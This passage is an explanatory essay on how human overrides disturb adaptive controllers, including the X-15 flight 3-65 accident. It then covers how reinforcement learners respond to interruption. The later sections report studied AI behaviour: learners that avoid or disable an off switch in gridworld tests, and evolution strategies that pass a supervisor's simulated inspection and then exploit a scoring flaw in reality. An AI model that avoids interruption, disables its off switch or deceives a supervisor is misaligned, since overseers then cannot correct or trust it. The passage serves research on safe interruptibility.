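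The MIT rule can also fail without human intervention. Real plants respond with a delay, and if γ or the target is large, the corrections to θ come too late and can grow instead of dying away. In the 1960s, control theorists began to derive adaptation laws from a proof of stability, using a method the Russian mathematician Lyapunov published in 1892. The method requires finding a quantity V, similar to energy, that is zero only when the system is in the desired state and that never increases.

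A plant with one lag shows how the proof works. Let the plant obey dy/dt = −a·y + k·u, with k positive and the command u equal to θ·r. The reference model has the same lag and the gain the designer wants. If θ* is the ideal value of θ, subtracting the model from the plant gives:

de/dt = −a·e + k·(θ − θ*)·r

The function V = ½e² + (k/2γ)·(θ − θ*)² combines the tracking error e with the parameter error θ − θ*. If the controller adapts θ by dθ/dt = −γ·e·r, the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel, leaving dV/dt = −a·e². V can therefore never rise, so e and θ stay bounded, and for any bounded target e shrinks to zero.

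This is much stronger than anything the MIT rule offers, but it doesn't guarantee that θ reaches θ*. It also depends on several assumptions: the plant has the form the designer wrote down, its parameters stay constant, the sign of k is known, no disturbance enters, and the actuator carries out the command. An override breaks the last assumption. If a person holds the actuator at h, the same algebra gives:

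dV/dt = −a·e² + k·e·(h − θ·r)

When the person holds the actuator below the command, h − θ·r is negative. The plant falls behind the model, so e is also negative and the product of the two is positive. So V can grow, and θ can move away from its ideal value for as long as the hold lasts.

Some later designs correct for a similar problem, an actuator at the end of its travel. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a controller that uses the actuator's known limits to calculate how much of the error comes from hitting them. It subtracts that part and adapts only to the rest. The same subtraction should work when a person holds the actuator, but only if a sensor measures the actuator's position, because a controller that has only the limits to work from cannot detect a hand holding the valve halfway between them.

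### An override inside a self-tuning regulator

A self-tuning regulator, like the self-tuning furnace controller, uses an estimator to track how the plant responds, then chooses its commands as if the estimate were exact. The smallest possible version has one unknown number. Let the plant be y = 2u and let b be the controller's estimate of the 2. The target is 10, so the command is u = 10/b. After each step the estimator compares the output with its prediction, b·u, and corrects b:

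b ← b + 0.01·u·(y − b·u)

The estimate starts at the correct value, 2. A person then holds the actuator at 1, so the output is 2 whatever the controller commands. The estimator still uses the commanded u.

| Step | Command | Predicted output | Actual output | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 10 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.37 |

After three steps, the next command is about 27. If the person lets go now, the output jumps to about 54, more than five times the target. Each step makes b smaller, and a smaller b makes the next command larger, which makes the next correction larger. Holding for one more step would push b to about −1.8. The controller would then have the wrong sign for the plant, and on release the output would go to about −11.

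Recovery is also slow, even after an override of only three steps. On release at step three, the output of 54 is so far above the prediction of 10 that the estimator overshoots and raises b to about 12. The command then drops below 1 and the output below 2. Because the correction is proportional to u, small commands change the estimate very little, and the output takes roughly a hundred steps to return to within 10% of the target.

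None of this happens if the estimator receives the true position of the actuator. With u at 1, it predicts an output of 2, measures 2 and leaves b unchanged. The command stays at 5 throughout the override, and the output goes straight to 10 on release. The repair requires one sensor, or one wire from an existing sensor. The same remedy prevents integrator windup in a fixed controller, but omitting it does more harm in an adaptive one.

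### Drift and its remedies

Giving an estimator the actuator's true position isn't always enough, because the input also has to vary for it to learn. Suppose the model has two unknowns, y = b·u + c, where c is a constant offset, and the true values are still b = 2 and c = 0. While a person holds the actuator at 1, the measurements determine only the sum, b + c = 2. The values b = 0.5 and c = 1.5 fit them as well as the true values do, and a little sensor noise can move the estimates there. When the person lets go, the controller would calculate a command of (10 − 1.5)/0.5 = 17 to reach an output of 10, and the actual output would be 34.

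Control theorists call an input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough to identify all the parameters. Good control tends to remove this variation, because a plant held steady at its target keeps producing nearly the same measurement. When a person overrides the controller and holds a valve still, that input doesn't vary at all.

Many self-tuning regulators also discount old data to track a changing plant. If each measurement counts for 1% less at every step, and nothing informative arrives for 500 steps, the estimator's sensitivity to new data can grow about 150-fold. The first movement after a long, steady hold can then shift the estimates sharply.

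In the early 1980s Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that the stability proofs could also fail without any override. Their adaptive law assumed a plant with a single slow lag, but their simulated plant also had two much faster lags, like those that real actuators add and designers usually leave out. With a steady target and a modest oscillating disturbance on the measured output, the loop settled at first. The feedback gain then crept upwards past the limit set by the neglected lags, and the system went unstable. The gain crept upwards because the adaptive law multiplied the error by the measured output. Both contained the disturbance, so their product contained its square, which never averages to zero.

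The results started a long argument about whether adaptive control was safe to use, and engineers proposed several remedies. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. Bounds keep each parameter within a range the designer considers plausible. Leakage pulls the parameters gently back towards their original values. The controller can also pause adaptation when conditions make the data unreliable.

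These fixes don't all help with an override. In the table above, the prediction error is 8 at every step, so a dead zone wide enough to cover it would stop the controller from learning almost anything. Bounds work better. If the designer limits b to between 1 and 4, b stops falling at 1, and the output on release is 20 instead of 54. That is still twice the target, but it won't get worse however long the person holds on. Leakage slows the drift but also weakens the controller's response to a plant that really has changed.

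Pausing works perfectly in this example because b stays at 2. But people often step in because something has broken. If the plant's true gain drops from 2 to 1 just before the override, a paused controller resumes with the wrong estimate, while one that measures the actuator can learn the new gain from the person's commands. Measurement is therefore better if the sensor is reliable, with pausing as a sensible fallback.

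### The X-15's adaptive controller

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 rocket plane 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it climbed under rocket power, once to 354,200 feet, before gliding back. Near the top of a high flight, the air was so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, but on the way down they became powerful within seconds. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. In the other two, the pilot selected the gains by hand.

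The MH-96 had a reference model for the aircraft's rate of rotation, but instead of using the MIT rule, it kept its gain as high as it could without making the loop oscillate. A filter picked out the frequency at which the loop would begin to oscillate. Small motors turned the gain down when the oscillation at that frequency was stronger than a fixed threshold, and up when it was weaker. The controller could therefore adjust its gain without measuring airspeed or air density. In dense air the tail was effective, so oscillation began at a low gain and the controller settled there. In thin air the gain rose to its maximum.

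NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) found that the adaptive system had advantages across 65 flights. During re-entry, its high gain damped out swings before the air loads built up. In the report, a pilot rates the adaptive X-15 "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain X-15s above the atmosphere and during re-entry. The system had only two lasting failures that affected its performance. In ordinary flight, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain controllers about the same.

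The gain changer could set the gain too high or too low, and the pilot could cause either error. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements all contained some of the frequency it was designed to detect, so they lowered the gain when it should have stayed high. Early in development, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain far enough to switch off the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. Engineers added a filter and changed the switching logic to prevent this.

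A large command could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation that would normally have lowered the gain. The gain then climbed past the safe level, and the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all the movement available for roll. NASA's report describes two flights on which the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll for this reason. On one of them, a rather modest pitch command from the pilot, combined with some roll, triggered the loss of control.

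### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, with a planned maximum height of 250,000 feet. One of the experiments was a moving probe in a wingtip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the probe's motor began to arc one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, and put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. Adams soon reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and ground control acknowledged them.

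The noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gain down. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, this would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. But the aircraft switched its steering rockets on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%, on the assumption that a high gain meant thin air. The falsely low gain therefore kept the rockets off for most of the time Adams was above the atmosphere and needed them.

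Nothing in the cockpit showed that this was happening. At first the tail surfaces still worked well enough to hide the loss. After that, the rockets happened to come back on just before each of Adams's scheduled manoeuvres, so the aircraft responded. Adams could have overridden the automatic switching, but had no clear reason to. While Adams was deliberately rocking the wings during one manoeuvre, the aircraft banked further than planned and its nose began to drift to the right. The noise also disengaged the pitch and roll controls at one point, and Adams re-engaged them within about five seconds.

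Just after the highest point of the flight, about 261,000 feet, Adams switched to a separate stick on the left of the cockpit that worked the steering rockets directly. This manually overrode a failing automatic system, and his commands reached the rockets. But the main attitude display was in a precision mode, and his corrections were consistent with reading it as if it were in its normal mode. They turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. Twenty seconds after he changed sticks, the flight controller told him that the aircraft was a little high but in "real good shape."

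Adams reported a spin less than a minute after taking the left stick. By then the aircraft was flying sideways at about five times the speed of sound. He held the controls against the spin for most of it, and after three turns the aircraft came out at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45° dive.

Thompson and Welsh explain that Adams's large commands and the fast rotation during the spin hid the signals that would normally have reduced the MH-96's gain, so it reached its maximum in all three axes. Adams had reasonably applied full control against the spin, but this helped keep the gain high. The gain did not drop as it needed to when the aircraft fell into thicker air. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began swinging through 20° at their maximum speed of 26° per second, and Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later, at about 60,000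 feet, the aircraft broke up, and Adams was killed.

### Whether disengaging would have saved the aircraft

Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when they took over with the left stick. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams forgot to do so, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. The mechanism supports this, because the oscillation needed excessive gain in the MH-96's loop and could not have continued with the loop open.

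Adams might not have survived even with the MH-96 disengaged. The nose was already pointing well off course when he took the left stick, and his corrections, based on a misreading, would probably have led to the spin whether or not the system was engaged. Disengaging it would also have removed its damping. In a 1971 report, NASA judged a successful re-entry from high altitude unlikely without such damping, which is why the designers had duplicated most of the system. The finding is therefore strong evidence about what caused the break-up, but weaker evidence about whether disengaging the MH-96 would have changed the outcome of the flight.

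A better override may have been to keep the MH-96 running and force its gain down. Thompson and Welsh attribute Adams's failure to reduce the gain manually to the lack of any warning, the violent motion and the g-forces. The system's minimum gain was high enough for acceptable handling and, except at the very highest air pressures, low enough to avoid oscillation. Reducing the gain would have kept the damping while removing the fault. But Adams would have had to diagnose a problem in the gain changer within seconds, in a tumbling aircraft, with no instrument that showed it.

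Barshi and colleagues put more weight on an earlier decision by ground control, which had more time. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it once the malfunctions were clear. Telemetry had become erratic one minute after release, one controller had noticed that altitude and speed disagreed with radar, and another had reported a control problem during the wing-rocking. They also blame management for allowing an experiment on board without testing it in flight conditions. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly stress the combination of electrical, control and instrument failures, and design oversights in the cockpit interface.

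Thompson and Welsh attribute the loss of control partly to the aircraft's hardware and partly to its adaptive controller. They write that separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented this particular failure even with the adaptive controller, but that in theory the controller should have coped with such practical compromises. They doubt that it was worth the trouble, because fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

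The accident record can't settle that last question. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The two fixed-gain X-15s made the programme's other 134 flights without a death. However, if one fatal accident had happened on a random flight, there would have been about a one in three chance that it involved the adaptive aircraft. The mechanism of the accident is more useful than the count because it shows that an adaptive gain can turn a pilot's correct response into a new fault that appears only after the original emergency is over.

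### A modern controller for the same aircraft

Dydek and colleagues asked in 2008 whether four decades of stability theory would have made a difference. They simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 controller, then replaced the inner part of the controller with their own design. The design starts with fixed gains scheduled for ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive layer on top compares the aircraft's behavior with a reference model, keeps its own parameters within bounds and corrects for actuators at their limits. The combination is provably stable under the model's assumptions.

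Dydek and colleagues simulated the failure by cutting the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80%, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, which drifted slowly in heading and then entered a spin much like the real one. The new controller finished the flight with performance close to normal, although the damaged surface had the effect of only 6° of movement in each direction instead of 30°. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with their controller.

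The simulation is good evidence that the new design handles a damaged surface better than the MH-96 did. It is much weaker evidence about flight 3-65, because no tail surface lost 80% of its effect on that flight. Instead, a disturbance lowered a gain and switched off the steering rockets, and a misread display caused much of the remaining trouble. Dydek and colleagues also worked from the radio transcript, saying that recorded crash data were unavailable, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight that included the pitch gain.

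The simulation leaves out the pilot, its most important omission for the question of override. A PID controller steers along the planned path in place of Adams, so the simulation doesn't include a pilot reading the wrong display, taking the left stick or holding full control against a spin. Dydek and colleagues note that their simulated aircraft could not recover from the spin as Adams did. The controller's proof therefore covers a damaged aircraft, but not a person whose commands disturb the adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, later developed the same approach, again with gain scheduling and a correction for actuator limits.

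### The F-15 with a neural network

By the 2000s NASA was interested in adaptive control mainly as a way to keep damaged aircraft flying. In 2006 it tested neural networks on a modified F-15. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how the networks adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands in flight whenever the aircraft's behavior differed from that of a reference model. To simulate damage, the engineers froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces or altered the signal to the small forward wings that kept the aircraft stable.

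To counter drift, the design used dead zones, which stopped the networks from constantly adapting to small errors, and limits on the size of the networks' weights, which also restricted their authority. Pilots had three ways to disengage the system. Engaging it took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room checked each selection, so pilots were unlikely to turn it on by accident.

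The aircraft could also disengage the networks by itself, through a floating limiter. If a network command crossed an outer boundary, the system disengaged immediately. Inside that boundary was a narrower window that slowly followed the command, which let the limiter separate useful adaptation from a runaway by speed, as a simple limit on size cannot. A network could therefore make a large correction over several seconds, as it must to balance an aircraft with a stuck tail surface. A command that moved quickly hit the edge of the window and was slowed down, and if it stayed there the system disengaged.

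With one tail surface stuck, a pitch command also rolled the aircraft, and the adaptive networks in the original design failed to reduce this unwanted coupling. The handling became acceptable only after the engineers replaced the design's yaw control with a more conventional method. Compensating for the failure also put unusual loads on the airframe. When the left tail surface stuck 4° from its normal position, the right one moved by 3° and each aileron by more than 5° to balance it. The team kept to manoeuvres with a predicted load below 70% of the design limit.

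Two of the programme's engineers, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reported in 2007 that with a frozen tail surface, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots tended to get into oscillations in roll. Such oscillations arise when the pilot's corrections come too late and add to the motion they are meant to stop. The corrections are harder to time when the controller changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is learning it.

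### Manual steering with an adaptive gain

NASA next flew model-reference controllers on a modified F/A-18. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three adaptive designs of increasing complexity with a non-adaptive controller under simulated failures (*Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*). Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues extended the comparison to failures that made pitch and roll interfere with each other (*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*). By then, engineers knew from several programmes that a pilot and an adaptive controller could work against each other, and a further experiment on the same aircraft studied this directly.

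The controller came from the Space Launch System, NASA's large Moon rocket. It multiplies the output of an ordinary PID controller by an adaptive gain between 0.5 and 2. The gain rises when the rocket fails to follow its planned path and falls when the controller's commands contain too much rapid movement, which usually means the control loop is shaking the structure or the fuel in the tanks. A leakage term pulls the gain back towards 1. This design is more cautious than the MH-96, because the gain has firm bounds and returns to normal by itself.

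*Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by Hanson, Miller and colleagues, describes tests in which an F/A-18 imitated a rocket's motion in pitch. The pilot could take over from the autopilot by pressing a button on the stick. The engineers left the adaptive gain on after the takeover in some runs and switched it off in others. Two pilots flew 25 runs in six conditions, including normal flight, failed engine actuators and sloshing fuel.

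Combining manual and adaptive control caused trouble even in normal flight, when the gain should have stayed near 1. In three of four comparisons, the pilots had to work harder with adaptation on, tracked the path less accurately and rated the handling the same or worse. Hanson and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. The controller responded to the pilot's quick corrections as if the rocket were shaking, and lowered the gain. This made the rocket less responsive, so the pilot pushed harder and the gain fell further.

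A pilot's corrections could disturb the gain more after a failure. In a run with a gust of wind and two failed actuators, the gain should have stayed near 1 and then climbed towards 2. Instead, one pilot's corrections drove it back and forth between 0.5 and 2, a fourfold change in the strength of the response, and the pilot reported an oscillation that seemed to be growing. On the next attempt, the pilot adapted to the controller by no longer trying to control the path tightly, and the gain behaved almost as it did under the autopilot. Adapting in this way would be difficult in an emergency.

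Adaptation did help in some conditions. When the fuel was prone to slosh, one pilot's commands made the sloshing grow until the simulated rocket was lost after about 48 seconds. With adaptation on, the same pilot completed the run. When the structure was unstable, adaptation only delayed the failure. After the wind gust and actuator failures, the autopilot without adaptation lost the rocket, while a pilot flying without adaptation kept the loads within limits. But neither pilot did better than the autopilot with adaptation on.

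Two pilots and 25 runs are too few to show how often these problems would occur. The pilots also changed their technique along the way, so comparisons between early and late runs are unreliable. The feedback loop between pilot and controller is still well supported, because the recorded gain fell when the pilots' commands became more aggressive and recovered when they eased off.

Hanson and colleagues advise against using manual steering and the adaptive gain together unless engineers change one of them. They suggest filtering the pilot's commands, making the stick stiffer when the pilot moves it rapidly, or redesigning the part of the controller that registers the pilot's commands as vibration. Switching adaptation off at takeover would also break the feedback loop, but it would remove the protection that saved the sloshing run. Relying on pilot technique is the least promising option, because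 a crew would probably take over only after something had failed, when people naturally make larger and faster corrections.

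## Overriding a system that learns from reward

An override can spoil an adaptive controller's estimates, but the controller doesn't learn to avoid places where people often step in. A reinforcement learner may learn to avoid them if overrides reduce its reward, depending on its update rule and on what its log records when a person takes over.

### States, actions and value estimates

A reinforcement learner chooses actions based on its state, which is the situation it is in, such as a robot's position in a building. After each action, it receives a reward, which is a number the designer has attached to the outcome, and enters a new state. Simple learners keep a table that estimates, for every state s and action a, the total reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate for its current state, but occasionally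 takes a random one to explore.

After each step, the learner moves one entry towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·V − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the speed of learning, and γ, the discount, makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of the next state, s′, and two standard algorithms calculate it differently:

Q-learning: V = the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

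Sarsa: V = Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that comes next in the log

Q-learning calculates the value of an action as if the best action will follow, whatever happens in practice. It is called off-policy because it can learn the best behaviour while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including its mistakes.

### A robot with two routes

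Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route that earns a reward of 6 or a short one that earns 10. On half of the short trips, a person turns the robot back midway, and the trip earns 0. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

The robot has already learned that at the halfway point "continue" is worth 10 and "turn back" is worth 0. Its estimate for the short route is 8, and α is 0.1. On the next trip the person turns it back. Sarsa uses the value of the action that followed, which is 0, so its estimate falls from 8 to 7.2. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available at the halfway point, which is still 10, so its estimate rises from 8 to 8.2. If the person lets the robot through on the following trip, Sarsa's estimate rises to 7.48 and Q-learning's rises to 8.38.

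Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate moves towards 10 half the time and towards 0 the other half, so it settles around 5. This is less than the 6 from the long route, so the robot switches to that route, where the person can no longer stop it. If the person stepped in on fewer than 40% of trips, the robot would stay on the short route. Q-learning's estimate goes to 10, so the robot keeps taking the short route and earns 5 a trip on average, when it could have earned 6 by avoiding the person.

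Q-learning is unaffected by the person's overrides only if the log records "turned back" as the action taken. If it instead records "continued", the action the robot had chosen, then "continue" seems to earn 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, and its entry falls to 5. The best action at the halfway point is now worth 5, so Q-learning also values the short route at 5 and the robot takes the long one. The self-tuning regulator had the same weakness and the same remedy, which is to give the learner the action the actuator actually carried out.

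### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines this problem mathematically. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

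Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The learner has its own policy, π, and a designer adds a substitute policy, πINT, such as "stop moving", and a function I that determines when an interruption is due. With a further probability θ, the chance that the robot then obeys, its behaviour becomes:

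probability of action a = θI·πINT(a) + (1 − θI)·π(a)

The learner's policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and πINT, θ can rise towards 1 in such a way that π ends up as good as the best policy for a world with no more interruptions. The strong version requires the gap between the two policies to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. The formula already includes obedience, and the definition adds that obeying must not, in the long run, change what the learner would do if left alone.

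Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets the strong version and that Sarsa fails even the weak one. Their counterexample has two states. Staying in the first state earns 0.9 a step, while moving to the second earns 1 a step but exposes the learner to interruptions that earn 0. If interruptions are frequent enough, Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it can't be interrupted. A slightly modified version, "Safe Sarsa", fixes this by updating its table during an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. On the short route that action would nearly always be "continue", so Safe Sarsa would value the route at close to 10.

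"Safely Interruptible Agents" also tests the idea on an ideal agent, to find out whether a highly intelligent agent must resist being overridden. This agent, which no computer could run, works through a list of all computable, deterministic worlds and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has observed, with bursts of random exploration in between. It meets the weak version of the definition of safe interruptibility if its exploration schedule is changed.

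### The conditions behind the proofs

The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and overrides can prevent this. If the person turns the robot back on every trip, the robot never carries out "continue" at the halfway point, so the entry for that action keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, Q-learning gives the short route a value of 0, and the robot avoids it.

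A camera can cause a similar problem even if the person steps in only half the time, because the robot then has two halfway states, one with the person in view and one without. The robot has never continued past the person, so the entry for that action is still 0, and the short route averages 5 again.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1, which means that the robot sometimes ignores the button. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the robot acts at random with probability c/√n and ignores an interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are at most 1. The chance that both happen is cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries everything infinitely often, even where someone always tries to stop it. If c′ is 1, the robot ignores 10% of interruptions on the 100th visit to a state and 1% on the 10,000th. A smaller c′ makes the button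 more reliable but slows learning.

Few people would accept such a button on a dangerous machine. If the button always works, the proof still holds wherever the person sometimes lets the robot through in a situation that looks the same to it. If the person never lets the robot through, it may learn to stay away.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, suggest another way to supply the missing experience. While a person has control, the learner continues the task in a simulation and collects the reward it would have earned. They also explain that switching off learning when someone presses the button may not be enough, because if the trial effectively ends there, the learner still collects less reward in it. Their method needs a good simulation of whatever the person has just prevented.

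The proof also requires that the number of states is finite, that the learner can get from any state to any other, and that α shrinks at a suitable rate. A robot that can drive off a pier breaks the second condition, because it cannot drive back. The result applies only in the limit of endless learning, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the first thousand trips.

An experiment by Möhn shows how easily a practical set-up can fall outside the proof. Two learners, Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa, balanced a pole on a moving cart. An interruption ended the attempt whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position moved left, from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 for the Sarsa variant. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the interruption ended the attempt instead of substituting another action. The learner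 could only treat the loss as a result of its own move, as it does when the log records "continued". Möhn found the results hard to interpret.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small test of interruption. A robot crosses a warehouse one tile at a time, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. The direct path goes through a corridor with an interruption tile, which half the time holds the robot in place until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button elsewhere disables the interruption but makes the path longer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, gives the direct path as 8 steps and the detour as 12.

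The direct path therefore earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29. The detour always earns 38, so a learner that maximises reward will press the button. Leike and colleagues judge safety by a separate score that the robot never receives and that counts only the episodes without an interruption. On that score, the direct path gets 42 and the detour gets 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners for a million steps in each run and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy learner, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow's program so that it learned from the forced move, "up", instead of the move it had chosen, "left".

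In 2026 Çağatan and Zhao, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the test to four language models without training them on it. The prompts listed the possible moves but didn't explain the goal or the tiles. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. The average safety scores were:

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 |
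| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 |

The scores are weak evidence of how these models respond to interruption. A model that wanders until time runs out gets −50, so GPT-4.1-mini's result mostly shows that it rarely reached the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's top score isn't good evidence of safety either, because in its written reasoning the model mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the item up. Researchers who use this test on language models need to read the reasoning as well as the score.

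### Learners whose actions someone modifies

Leike and colleagues' results suggested that off-policy learners ignore interruptions and on-policy learners avoid them. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this distinction doesn't correctly separate learners that ignore interruptions from those that avoid them. They extended the standard description of a learning task with a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the learner's whole policy. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process, and it covers a person's override, a built-in speed limit and a damaged motor.

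In such a task, "empirical Sarsa" updates its table with the next action carried out, while "virtual Sarsa" uses a next action drawn from its own policy, much as Safe Sarsa does. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified anything, again provided they try everything infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa takes account of later modifications but not of one to its current action, and in some tasks it has no stable answer to converge to. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that get the most reward, take account of every modification that affects reward.

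In one experiment, a learner chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it gets the setting it didn't choose. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor runs the learner's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times, and each one ended up with the same behaviour every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

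| Learner | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies scored highest by finding a policy that passes inspection and then exploits the flaw where that brings the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they exploit the flaw openly and the supervisor can fix it.

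A learner that ignores modifications to its actions ignores damage to itself as well as overrides. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a robot can drink a flask of whisky for a few extra points, but most of its later moves are random. Langlois and Everitt ran the off-switch test and a smaller version of the whisky test. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa generally left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can sometimes train a learner to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by logging the forced action after an override and the chosen action after damage. Even then, training may not settle. Some runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between using and leaving the off switch, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

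### Several learners at once

Overriding one machine can also affect what another machine learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because the small penalty for doing so is outweighed by the reward it gains when Adam doesn't brake. Adam can still brake, but he is afraid to when there is snow on the road.

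Several learners that keep adapting to one another may never reach a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced that part of the definition. They require that interruptions still allow unlimited exploration and don't change how a learner updates its estimates after a given action in a given state. Q-learners meet this requirement if they observe everyone's actions, because they can attribute a slow trip to Adam's braking. They don't meet it if they observe only their own actions, because the same action then seems to earn less.

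The fix is to signal every learner whenever a person interrupts any of them, then delete those steps from the data they learn from. Deletion is safe only if the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and the action, not on the outcome. If people interrupted a car every time it reached a particular junction, deletion would remove every arrival there, and the car would learn that the junction was unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues left open how to extend their results from learners that use tables to those that use neural networks, which might learn too much from the states that interruptions push them into.

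### Overrides after training has ended

A designer can prevent further learning from overrides by freezing the policy before release, but the frozen policy keeps what it learned in training. If the delivery robot learned by Sarsa while the person was there, it will keep taking the long route after the person has left.

An override can also disrupt a frozen policy with a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that fly through traffic with patchy sensor data. The drone's neural network keeps a running summary of what it has observed. When a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system takes over, the summary keeps updating on manoeuvres the network didn't choose. Conrad and colleagues compared pairs of flights that differed only in the interruption, and found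 a higher risk of collision after the network regained control. Integrator windup is a similar problem in fixed controllers, where the override disturbs the controller's state but leaves its rule unchanged.

The solution again begins with a signal. Conrad and colleagues gave the network the action it had proposed and a flag showing whether someone had replaced it. In training, they also stopped interrupted steps from directly rewarding or penalising the network's choice of actions, because someone else had chosen the action in those steps. The best of their three designs had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than an ordinary network, and flew just as well when it wasn't interrupted. The ordinary network had trained with the same interruptions, so training with overrides wasn't enough by itself. The simulation was simple, with one drone flying at constant speed in a horizontal plane,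 and the size of the improvement could be quite different in real traffic.

### Is indifference enough?

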